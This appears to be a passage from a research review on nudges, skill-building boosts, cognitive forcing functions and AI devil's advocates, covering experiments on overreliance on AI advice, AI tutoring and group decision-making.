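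But journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked, which inflates the average. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the same data for this and found no evidence that nudges work on average.

Such corrections have to estimate the missing studies from the pattern of published ones. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, largely avoided this problem by obtaining the full record of trials from two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. Across these 126 trials, covering 23 million people, nudges raised take-up by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap.

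A gain of 1.4 percentage points is worth having if the nudge is a line in a letter the government was sending anyway, but it is less impressive for a prompt that interrupts everyone. If a prompt takes five seconds and changes 1.4 decisions in 100, users spend about six minutes in total for each decision it changes.

An average of 1.4 points could mean that every nudge adds about 1.4, or that one in ten adds 14 and the rest add nothing. The kind of nudge matters a good deal. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* describes an earlier meta-analysis on healthy eating, in which making healthy food easier to reach worked better than nutrition labels or attractive pictures. Automatic enrolment in a pension also requires no action, and many people take none, so it reliably raises the number who join, though not necessarily how much they contribute. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues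 (2022) titled their reading of the evidence *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. A designer therefore can't use the average to predict the effect of a preselected fund, let alone that of a pop-up about diversification.

### Asking people to reconsider a post

Twitter, now X, ran one of the largest experiments on a prompt that asks people to think again. For six weeks in 2021, software looked for English replies that were probably offensive. Half of the 219,052 users who wrote one saw a message asking if they wanted to review it, with buttons to send, edit or delete, and the other half saw no message. The prompt was usually right, which gave it a big advantage over most drug alerts. In an earlier sample, 95% of the replies it would have flagged were judged toxic by a majority of human reviewers.

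*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports that people sent 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Many revisions achieved little. In a sample of 100 revisions, the researchers judged 37 less offensive than the originals and 3 more offensive. Another 18 only replaced letters in a swear word with asterisks or made a similar change.

Users who could see the prompt sent 5.8 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.2 in the other group, but they didn't send fewer replies in total. By a rough calculation from the paper's counts, users in the prompted group saw the message about 1.9 times each and cancelled or properly cleaned up about 16% of the replies that triggered it, which removed about 0.3 offensive replies per person. They also drafted about 0.1 fewer replies per person that qualified for a prompt. Most of the reduction therefore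 seems to have come from users cancelling or cleaning up replies when prompted.

The prompt also became less effective the more often people saw it. They cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw it and a smaller share each time after that, while the share they sent unchanged rose. Katsaros and colleagues found the same pattern within groups of users who had seen the prompt equally often, so the decline was not only because the most abusive users saw it most.

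In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer people wrote a second offensive reply, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. This could be a small boost, with people learning to stop themselves before the prompt appeared. But Twitter used the same software to flag replies and to count the offensive ones, so anyone who had learned to write insults that the software missed would also have counted as improved. Twitter could have checked by having people read a sample of later replies, and by switching the prompt off for some users to see whether they relapsed.

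In 2020, a milder Twitter prompt asked people about to share an unopened article if they wanted to read it first. TechRadar's *Twitter prompt for making people read articles before re-tweeting is effective* reports Twitter's own figure that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. That is a relative increase, such as from 10% to 14%, and some people may have opened articles without reading them. According to Nieman Lab, Twitter could detect only whether someone had opened the link on Twitter, so people who had read the article elsewhere were prompted anyway. Twitter planned to shrink the prompt after the first viewing "because we get that you get it".

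### Skills that last

One of the better-tested boosts teaches people to turn percentages into counts. The earlier calculation about an agent's warnings used counts, such as 10 harmful actions in 1,000 instead of 1%. Counts make it easier to see that most of the warnings are false.

Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite experiments in which natural frequencies improved the reasoning of students, patients, doctors and lawyers. If an assistant converts a percentage for the user, it provides a short-term boost, and the next percentage may be just as confusing. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) instead used a computer tutorial to teach people to convert the numbers themselves, and found no drop in performance after 15 weeks.

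The skill lasted impressively long, but it is narrow, and people given a probability problem know to use it. In ordinary life, they also have to notice that the rule applies. Phishing lessons, a boost against manipulation, seem to fail at this step, since many employees knew the rules but weren't thinking about them while they cleared their inboxes.

Simple rules may be easier to keep using. In another experiment that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe, small-business owners learned to keep business and personal money in separate drawers and to move cash between them only with a written IOU. This kind of training improved their financial practices significantly more than a standard accounting course did.

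### What people can do once the AI is gone

Education researchers have started to apply the removal test to AI assistants. They let people practise with an AI system, then take it away and see what those people can do alone.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school maths students in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints teachers had helped design, and a third had only textbooks and notes. According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with no AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it. Students with the hints solved 127% more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as those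 who had never had AI.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar loss after about ten minutes. In their second experiment, 585 adults worked through fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers removed the sidebar without warning for the last three problems. People who had been given GPT-5 solved 71% of these problems, while the others solved 77%. The table divides the GPT-5 group by how they said they had used it.

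| Group | Last three problems solved | Last three problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 77% | 7% |
| Had it, mainly for answers | 65% | 13% |
| Had it, mainly for hints or clarification | 76% | 5% |
| Had it, didn't use it | 89% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, so the table can't show that asking for answers caused the worse results. The groups had done about equally well on three easy problems beforehand, but those who ignored the AI may have been more confident or more determined.

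Experiments that assign people a way of using AI are more informative. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, identified six in which researchers steered randomly chosen learners towards working with an AI tool rather than copying from it, for example by making it withhold answers or by requiring students to take notes. In four, steering raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, written guidance got students to paste questions into the chatbot less but didn't raise their exam scores. In the sixth, a specially designed tutor was no better than ordinary ChatGPT.

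Friction isn't always necessary for learning, though. In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Those allowed unrestricted use of any AI tool scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test taken without AI. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The benefit seemed to last for students who had asked the AI for explanations, but to vanish for the few who mainly had it write for them.

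Both groups spent about the same time studying, so this experiment doesn't capture the learning students may lose when AI lets them finish early and stop. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from a commercial learning platform and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained.

### A tutor that waits and a tutor that steps in

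Students may also make little use of a good tutor. Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education non-profit Khan Academy, can coach students without giving them answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Almost every student tried it, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI.

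Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, built a tutor that students couldn't ignore. They taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fences. After a wrong answer, one group entered a chat where the AI asked smaller questions until they got the problem right or ran out of turns. Other groups saw the correct answer, with or without an explanation. The chat is a cognitive forcing function because it makes people attempt the problem and then work on their own mistake.

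People in the chat group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on new problems of the kinds they had practised. They also found the session less frustrating, though it took 13.3 minutes rather than about 7. The researchers had predicted that the chat would teach people no more than explanations and feel like more effort. Chat users did no better on problems that required a different skill or combined several. The gain was only just statistically significant, and everyone took the test straight after the session. The other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more practice.

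*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) did use a delayed test. The most encouraging results came from building the AI into a routine that kept students practising until they got three correct answers in a row. Even these gains were marginal and mostly limited to material the students had practised.

A tutor that steps in also has to know when to stop. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) tested a question-asking AI tutor on 165 British pupils, with human tutors checking every message before it went out. After a session with the AI, pupils got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. The difference between the AI and the human tutors could be due to chance. When the supervising tutors changed a message,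 they most often did so to adjust the pace so that pupils wouldn't get frustrated. One described a pupil who had found the answer and wanted to leave while the AI was still asking why the answer was right.

### Which approach wears out sooner?

Users are most likely to tune out prompts they see repeatedly, and the Twitter experiment directly shows their response declining. *Reconsidering Tweets* recommends changing the wording or design over time, but in the app-store experiment a changing design only slowed the decline. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of messages that interrupt endless scrolling through short videos, also cautions that users may come to ignore prompts that never adapt, and leaves the long-term effect to future research.

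A default such as the preselected fund should be much less vulnerable to being tuned out, because it works even when people pay no attention. That also makes a bad default risky, since a user who has stopped reading the form will accept it as readily as a good one.

Once someone has learned a skill, there is no message left to tune out, but they can forget the skill. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the advantage of the students who used AI roughly halved in a week, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure that it shrank at all. People can also tire of the lessons before they learn anything. On habituation, the evidence therefore favours boosts over repeated prompts, but only for people who finish the training, and it comes from separate experiments on very different tasks. A fairer test would randomly assign investors to get either a warning on every risky order or a single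 short lesson, then compare their orders after six months, with the warnings switched off for half of the investors who had been getting them.

### Autonomy, effort and who benefits

Supporters of nudging point out that a form has to list something first, so designers influence people whether they mean to or not and may as well do it helpfully. Nudges are also cheap, and they reach people who wouldn't sit through a lesson. On Twitter, habitual offenders cancelled their first flagged reply as often as people who were flagged only once. Khanmigo, by contrast, could help only the students who chose to talk to it.

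The objection to nudges is that they may exploit a weakness, such as inertia, without the person's knowledge. A boost needs the person's cooperation, so its purpose has to be open and people can decline it. Disclosing a nudge would answer part of the objection, and *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that nudges work about as well when disclosed. It also reports that they work better when people already wanted the option. An assistant could therefore say, "I've selected a broad fund because you told me you want to retire on this money," and the nudge would probably lose little of its effect.

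Boosts take more effort, and people don't always want to learn. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment in which management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4 but afterwards knew no more than colleagues who had used ordinary online resources. Getting better results without learning more may be sensible for people who will always have the tool and can recognise its mistakes, but it is a poor choice for a trainee who will later have to check the tool's work. Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

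Hertwig recommends considering boosts when people's goals differ or are uncertain, and when the aim is lasting behaviour that carries over to new situations. By that standard, a default suits someone who invests once and mainly wants to avoid a disaster, while someone who chooses investments every month has more reason to spend ten minutes learning the rule. Hertwig also sees skills as a defence against "commercial nudging". For example, a bank's assistant might preselect the fund that earns the bank the highest fees, and a customer who has learned to compare fees has some chance of noticing.

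## Does making people think first reduce overreliance on AI?

A cognitive forcing function makes people think about the decision in front of them, whereas a default can work on people who aren't thinking and a boost gives them a skill to use later. The idea comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses come from bias or from putting the facts together badly rather than from lack of knowledge. Hospitals have tried checklists, short "diagnostic time-outs", and rules that require a doctor to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which such measures improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias in advance. Similarly, warnings worked better than lessons in the 2021 phishing trial.

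### Four designs

Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant whether a lease lets the landlord raise the rent mid-year. The assistant could ask the tenant to read the lease and commit to an answer, then show its own answer and let the tenant change theirs. People who see the AI's answer first tend to start from it, whereas someone who has already chosen a different answer may wonder why the AI disagrees.

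The assistant could also make the tenant wait 30 seconds. Designers hope people will use the time to form their own view, but the tenant may look at a phone instead.

A lighter design shows the answer only when the tenant clicks a button, so tenants who don't need help never have to see it. This may also avoid the resistance people sometimes feel towards advice they didn't ask for.

Finally, the assistant could show its answer but keep the "Accept" button inactive until the tenant answers a question about it, such as what the assistant assumed about the type of lease. This makes the tenant examine the AI's reasoning, whereas a delay or a hidden answer gives the tenant a chance to think through the problem alone.

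*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that withholding the answer at first is a partial solution, because the AI still explains only its own recommendation. If a tenant asks whether a rent increase is allowed and the assistant's answer is yes, the tenant waits 30 seconds and then reads only the arguments for yes.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs on 199 online workers, in sessions of about 15 minutes. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options.

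A simulated AI suggested answers and explained how each replacement would change the carbohydrate content and the flavour. It identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the other cases, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested removing an ingredient that contained little.

Some people worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes along with how confident it was. The rest had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. Each person answered two blocks of questions, with a different design in each.

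When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time. With the forcing designs, they accepted it 48% of the time, and the share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. But people without AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. On a stricter measure that also counted the choice of replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so designers can't use this experiment to choose between them.

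Forcing people to think first also did not improve their overall performance across the questions. The table shows rough estimates, calculated from the paper's averages, for every 100 choices of which ingredient to remove.

| AI's suggestion | Questions | Right without AI | Right with immediate suggestion | Right with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75 | 30 | 54 | 50 |
| Wrong | 25 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
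| Total | 100 | 42 | 56 | 57 |

With forcing, people gained about five right answers when the AI was wrong but lost about four when it was right, so some of the reduction in overreliance came with more under-reliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that the designs made people rely less on correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones.

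This trade-off gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, forcing would add about one right answer per hundred questions and lose about five. The estimate of the loss is imprecise, but the same reasoning applies to false alarms about rare dangers. Forcing makes more sense where the AI is often wrong, or where accepting a bad answer does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

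### Who benefits, and who dislikes it

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured this with a short questionnaire and split their participants into a higher and a lower half.

| When the AI was wrong | Higher half, immediate suggestion | Higher half, forcing | Lower half, immediate suggestion | Lower half, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
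| Accepted the wrong ingredient | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |

The researchers conclude that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy thinking, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The drop in overreliance was statistically significant only in the half of participants who enjoy thinking more. But overreliance fell by 20 percentage points in one half and 13 in the other, which is weak evidence that the groups differ, and the lower half gained almost as many right answers. The contrast was clearer when people also had to choose the best replacement, because only the higher half improved significantly on that measure. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier research that also found that people who enjoy thinking gain more when an AI gives an explanation without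 a recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues also write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings don't show this very clearly. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the AI at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it, and their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, although people did find the forcing designs more complex.

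The evidence for a trade-off is mainly that higher trust and liking correlated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. That could be because people dislike being made to think, or because people who trust an AI accept more of its mistakes. The higher half did clearly like forcing less, and they also seemed to benefit most from it. A company that chose its designs by customer satisfaction might therefore remove the friction for the users who benefit most from it.

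### An extra click before asking for help

People can also avoid an AI's wrong answer by not asking for it. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), Collins, Chen and colleagues gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on US foreign policy, elementary mathematics, high-school computer science and high-school biology. Participants could press a button to see which answer a language model would choose.

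Everyone first took a quiz with five questions on each topic. In one of two randomly assigned groups, people who beat the model on a topic had to click a second button each time they wanted its prediction on that topic. A message asked if they really wanted to see the prediction and reminded them of the model's expected score and their own. Most of this group had the extra click for mathematics and foreign policy, 12 people had it for computer science, and nobody had it for biology.

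People in this group asked for the model's answer significantly less often in all four topics, including biology, but their accuracy did not change significantly. They also gave lower estimates of the model's ability across all topics and tended to be more confident in their own. Collins and colleagues suggest that people who learned of the model's weakness in mathematics may have assumed it was also weak in biology, or that the reminders may have made them more confident in general.

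People had the least reason to turn down the model's help in biology, since none of them had outperformed it there. If a message about one topic makes users doubt the assistant on every topic, even well-targeted friction can make them rely on it too little elsewhere. This did no detectable harm in this case, but another user might turn down help that matters.

The experiment can't show whether the click itself had any effect, because the click always came with the scores. It also doesn't measure overreliance directly, since some participants asked for the model's answer only out of curiosity or to check their own, and someone who asks may still reject a wrong answer. The quiz was also a crude test of expertise. A person who knows 60% of the answers in a topic would get at least four out of five right about a third of the time, so a few lucky guesses could steer them away from help.

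### Asking what a plan assumes

AI systems now often show users a plan before or alongside a long piece of work. Users might notice a mistake more easily in the plan than in the finished document, but they may also approve the plan because it looks sensible. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two exercises meant to prevent such hasty approval. In sessions of about an hour, 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step, or several irrelevant ones. Each draft followed its plan, so it contained the same error.

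Participants read the plan and draft, and rated how ready the work was to use. One group then picked a step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in choosing it, either by selecting an answer from a list or by writing their own. Another group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted participants as overreliant if, in their feedback, they accepted work that contained a planted error.

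The group that looked for assumptions overrelied least, and the "what if" group overrelied most. The difference was fairly small, with a Cramér's V of 0.19 (0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one). If the two groups were the same size and together missed about half the errors, that would mean their miss rates differed by about 19 percentage points. The assumptions group was also more accurate than the "what if" group across all five tasks, with a V of 0.12.

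However, the assumptions group did not differ significantly from the control group in either overreliance or accuracy. The evidence that one exercise works better than the other is therefore stronger than the evidence that either works better than a "Proceed" button. People in the assumptions group changed their rating of the work more often than the control group (V = 0.12), but that doesn't mean they found the error. Doing both exercises had no significant advantage over doing one or neither.

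The two exercises differed in how specific their questions were, as well as in the kind of thinking they required. An AI model had written the assumption questions for each step of each plan, while the "what if" questions came from a general template. The specific questions may have drawn people's attention to details of the plan that the general ones didn't.

One analysis in the paper seems to contradict the main result. In a statistical model that adjusts for individual differences, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy, 33%, compared with 52% for the control group. The same model also gives higher accuracy for tasks with planted errors, where the raw results show lower accuracy. Both reversals would make sense if the model counted wrong answers as right ones, and the analysis would then support the main result. The paper doesn't explain the contradiction.

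People's opinions of the exercises didn't reliably reflect what worked. They rated the two exercises together as more helpful than either alone, though the combination didn't make them better at finding errors. Ghosh and colleagues write that users found the "what if" exercise more helpful than the assumptions exercise, but the difference in ratings was not statistically significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried each exercise, six preferred assumptions and four preferred "what if". One person said the "what if" questions "interrupted my thought process".

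### When is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance on AI is often a choice. They argue that people compare the effort of checking an AI's answer with what they stand to gain, not necessarily consciously, and accept the answer when checking isn't worthwhile. Many researchers instead attribute overreliance to mental shortcuts that people take without noticing.

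The calculation is the same as for heeding a warning, except that a check may miss the mistake. If $q$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $s$ the chance that a check would reveal it, $L$ the loss from accepting a wrong answer and $k$ the cost of checking, then checking pays when

$$q \times s \times L > k$$

If the assistant is wrong about leases 10% of the time and a wrong answer takes the tenant an hour to sort out, a check that always revealed mistakes would save an average of six minutes per answer. It wouldn't be worth spending 20 minutes rereading the whole lease, but it would be worth following a link to the relevant clause and reading it for a minute.

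The researchers tested this idea with mazes in five experiments with 731 people. Most sessions took about 20 minutes. Participants had to find which of four exits was the real one, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. For some people, it also highlighted its route through the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In the first experiment, the highlighted route made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the route saves little effort. In a large maze, checking whether the AI's route runs into a wall is much easier than finding the way out.

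The next experiments varied how hard the explanation was to check. People accepted more wrong answers when the AI described its route in words, such as "left, up, right", than when it highlighted the route. They accepted about as many with the description in words as with no explanation. Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the route turned blue after passing through a wall, but only 15 people saw this version.

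People also overrelied less when the bonus for each correct maze was 50 cents than when it was one cent. In the last experiment, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations of harder mazes.

This account also suggests why forcing can work. A user who must wait 30 seconds for an answer can think during the wait without losing any time. A compulsory question makes the user spend some effort on checking, although the user can keep that effort small by guessing. The account may also help explain the results for AI plans. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that users can examine assumptions relatively easily, one step at a time, whereas a "what if" question requires them to imagine the consequences for the rest of the plan.

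Mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone can see when a route crosses a wall. A wrong medical diagnosis or lease summary may come with reasons that look sound. A tenant may follow every step of the argument without noticing that the assistant has overlooked a clause, so $s$ is low even if the argument is easy to read.

### Why explanations sometimes make things worse

In many experiments, showing people an AI's explanations did not reduce overreliance, and in some it made them accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Designers had expected explanations to solve overreliance because a person who sees bad reasoning should reject the conclusion. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many of these experiments used tasks in which checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the work. For example, when a question is about a passage, assessing the AI's explanation may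 take as much effort as reading the passage.

That explains why an explanation might do nothing, but not why one might do harm. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without judging its content. In the formula, a good explanation lowers $k$, the effort of checking, but any convincing explanation can also lower the user's estimate of $q$, the chance that the AI is wrong. If it lowers that estimate without making the answer much easier to check, the user has less reason to check than before.

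Research on language models fits this pattern. *Who Does What?* cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a model's answers were. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect answers. Clickable sources instead led people to accept more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones. A source can make an answer easier to check, unless the AI invented the source. Welzel and Vincent also describe research in which people were less likely to accept wrong answers that began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depended on the wording. Such phrases raise the user's estimate of $q$, and would be most useful if the AI used them mainly when it was more likely to be wrong.

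Hard-to-check explanations don't always increase overreliance. The written directions in the maze experiments didn't detectably increase it. But Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting the results, for instance by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and avoiding anything that made it seem human. A fluent chatbot is likely to inspire more trust than those written directions.

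Withholding part of an explanation can also make it harder to use. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of an AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better still. The partial solution was meant to make people think through the rest. The complete one may have worked better because it gave them more to check and took less effort to use.

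### Where forcing made no difference

Forcing has also failed in decisions with much higher stakes. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people who didn't enjoy mental effort. This gives some support to Buçinca and colleagues' worry that forcing benefits some people more than others. It also suggests that making people think may not help much if they lack the information or skill to recognise a wrong recommendation. In the meal experiment, people without AI got nearly half of the difficult questions right, so participants had useful knowledge to draw on when made to think.

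*Investigating Interaction Friction in Generative AI* (Malaguti, Karran and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary chatbot with versions that added a summary or a form. The additions did not significantly affect task performance, mental effort or how useful people found the AI. Filling in a form doesn't necessarily make people examine the AI's answer.

*Who Does What?* also cites research in which forcing may even have increased people's tendency to defer to a machine.

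### Fifteen minutes or several weeks

These studies were too short to show whether people keep thinking after weeks of answering the same questions. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes, the maze sessions about 20, and the review of AI plans about an hour. In the review of AI plans, people often examined the assumptions behind more steps than they had to, but they had only five tasks and could earn a bonus for good feedback. Someone who has to identify an assumption forty times a day might start picking the first option on the list.

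In the replication of the mouse-sweep experiments, people noticed less after more repetitions even with the sweep, which gives some reason for concern. A question about the content of an answer may stay effective for longer, since users can't always answer it with the same movement. Repetition could even help, if practice teaches people to look for assumptions without a prompt. Researchers could test this by applying the removal test after people have used a forcing design for several weeks.

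The time adds up in the meanwhile. A 30-second wait before each of forty answers takes 20 minutes a day.

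## When does an assistant's disagreement improve a decision?

An assistant can tell users that it disagrees, for example with a plan to move all their savings into one company's shares, instead of making them reconsider on their own. This may prevent a mistake, but the assistant may also misunderstand a good plan and talk the user out of it. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied when disagreement helps, mostly in groups of people.

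### Sincere dissent and the devil's advocate

A group that agrees too quickly may never consider the alternatives. A traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view regardless of their own opinion. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared this with having a member who sincerely disagreed, and measured the number and quality of solutions people proposed. Sincere dissent worked better than all three kinds of devil's advocate they tested: one whose real opinion was unknown to the others, one known to believe the assigned position, and one known to reject it.

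Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that used identical arguments for sincere and assigned dissent, to rule out the possibility that sincere dissenters simply argue better. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, and the experimenters had written all the other group members' messages in advance. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked for the objection. Nemeth and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison of this kind, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

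One explanation, given in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Another is that a sincere objection carries more information. Suppose 20 of every 100 plans that users propose are bad. If an assistant objects to all 100, a plan it objects to still has a 20% chance of being bad. If it objects to 15 of the 20 bad plans and 16 of the 80 good ones, then 15 of the 31 plans it objects to are bad, or 48%.

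An assistant instructed to object every time is much like a devil's advocate. Users may learn from its arguments, but not from the fact that it objected. An assistant that objects only when it finds a fault is more like a sincere dissenter, whether or not it has beliefs of its own. However, users may not be able to tell which kind they are using.

### AI as the devil's advocate

People who play devil's advocate may worry that the rest of the group will dislike them for it. An AI has an advantage in this role because it has no place in the group to lose. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested an AI devil's advocate in an experiment with 120 small groups, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction, saw one from an AI model called RiskComp, and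 discussed the case in a text chat before the group decided.

In 96 of the groups, GPT-3.5, now an old language model, joined the chat as a devil's advocate. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's majority. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied during the discussion when someone gave reasons for the view it opposed.

Of the four versions tested, only the one that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate, by 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about 7 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because the result only just reached statistical significance and testing four versions made it more likely that one would do so by chance. Arguing against the majority made no significant difference.

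The gain also came mostly in cases where RiskComp was more often right, and so where it was needed least. The researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences, and in the experiment it was right in only 37.5% of such cases, compared with 62.5% of the others. Groups that worked with the most successful version made the most accurate decisions but gave their own performance and teamwork the lowest ratings, so user ratings would be a poor guide to which version to keep.

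A newer experiment found a much larger improvement, but it tested more than a devil's advocate. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates. Everyone knew some facts about each candidate, and each member also had facts that the others lacked, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling their facts. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 could summarise the discussion, encourage quiet members to speak, or argue for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too early. After new messages, it rated the likely usefulness of each action from 0 to 100 and stepped in only if the highest score was above 70. It did not know the facts on the members' information sheets or which candidate was best.

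With GPT-5's help, 56.5% of groups chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The rate was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately, but people preferred the group messages.

The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the devil's advocate, because the same groups also got the summaries and the encouragement. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from helping groups reach full agreement, whereas a devil's advocate is meant to challenge agreement. Researchers could test this by rerunning the experiment with the summaries and encouragement but no objections.

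### One dissenter in a panel of AI advisers

People can also ask several AI systems the same question and see whether they agree. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people in Japan 50 short profiles and asked them to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. Each question had two possible answers. People gave an initial answer, saw predictions and reasons from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer.

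Three advisers were better than one in two of the three tasks. In the income task, for example, accuracy averaged 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

The table shows what happened with three advisers when the majority of them disagreed with the person's first answer.

| Task | Switched to a correct majority, all three agreed | Switched to a correct majority, one dissented | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, all three agreed | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, one dissented |
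|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

When one adviser dissented, people were much better at resisting wrong advice but much worse at accepting right advice, and overall they did no better. On the income task, they ended up right 51% of the time with a dissenter and 57% of the time when the panel was unanimous. There was no significant difference on the other two tasks.

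Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because these views weaken the pressure to conform. That pressure does seem to weaken, but there were only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with the majority agreed with the dissenting adviser. The result therefore shows what happens when an adviser supports a user's view, not when an assistant tells a user that they are wrong. The researchers also didn't choose when the advisers would disagree. The advisers probably disagreed more often on hard cases, where people had good reason to be cautious.

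People felt less confident after seeing the AI advisers disagree and more confident after seeing them all agree. One participant wrote, "Sometimes the three AIs disagreed, and it confused me." With five advisers, accuracy still rose after the advice when one dissented, but not when they split three to two.

### Helping a junior colleague disagree

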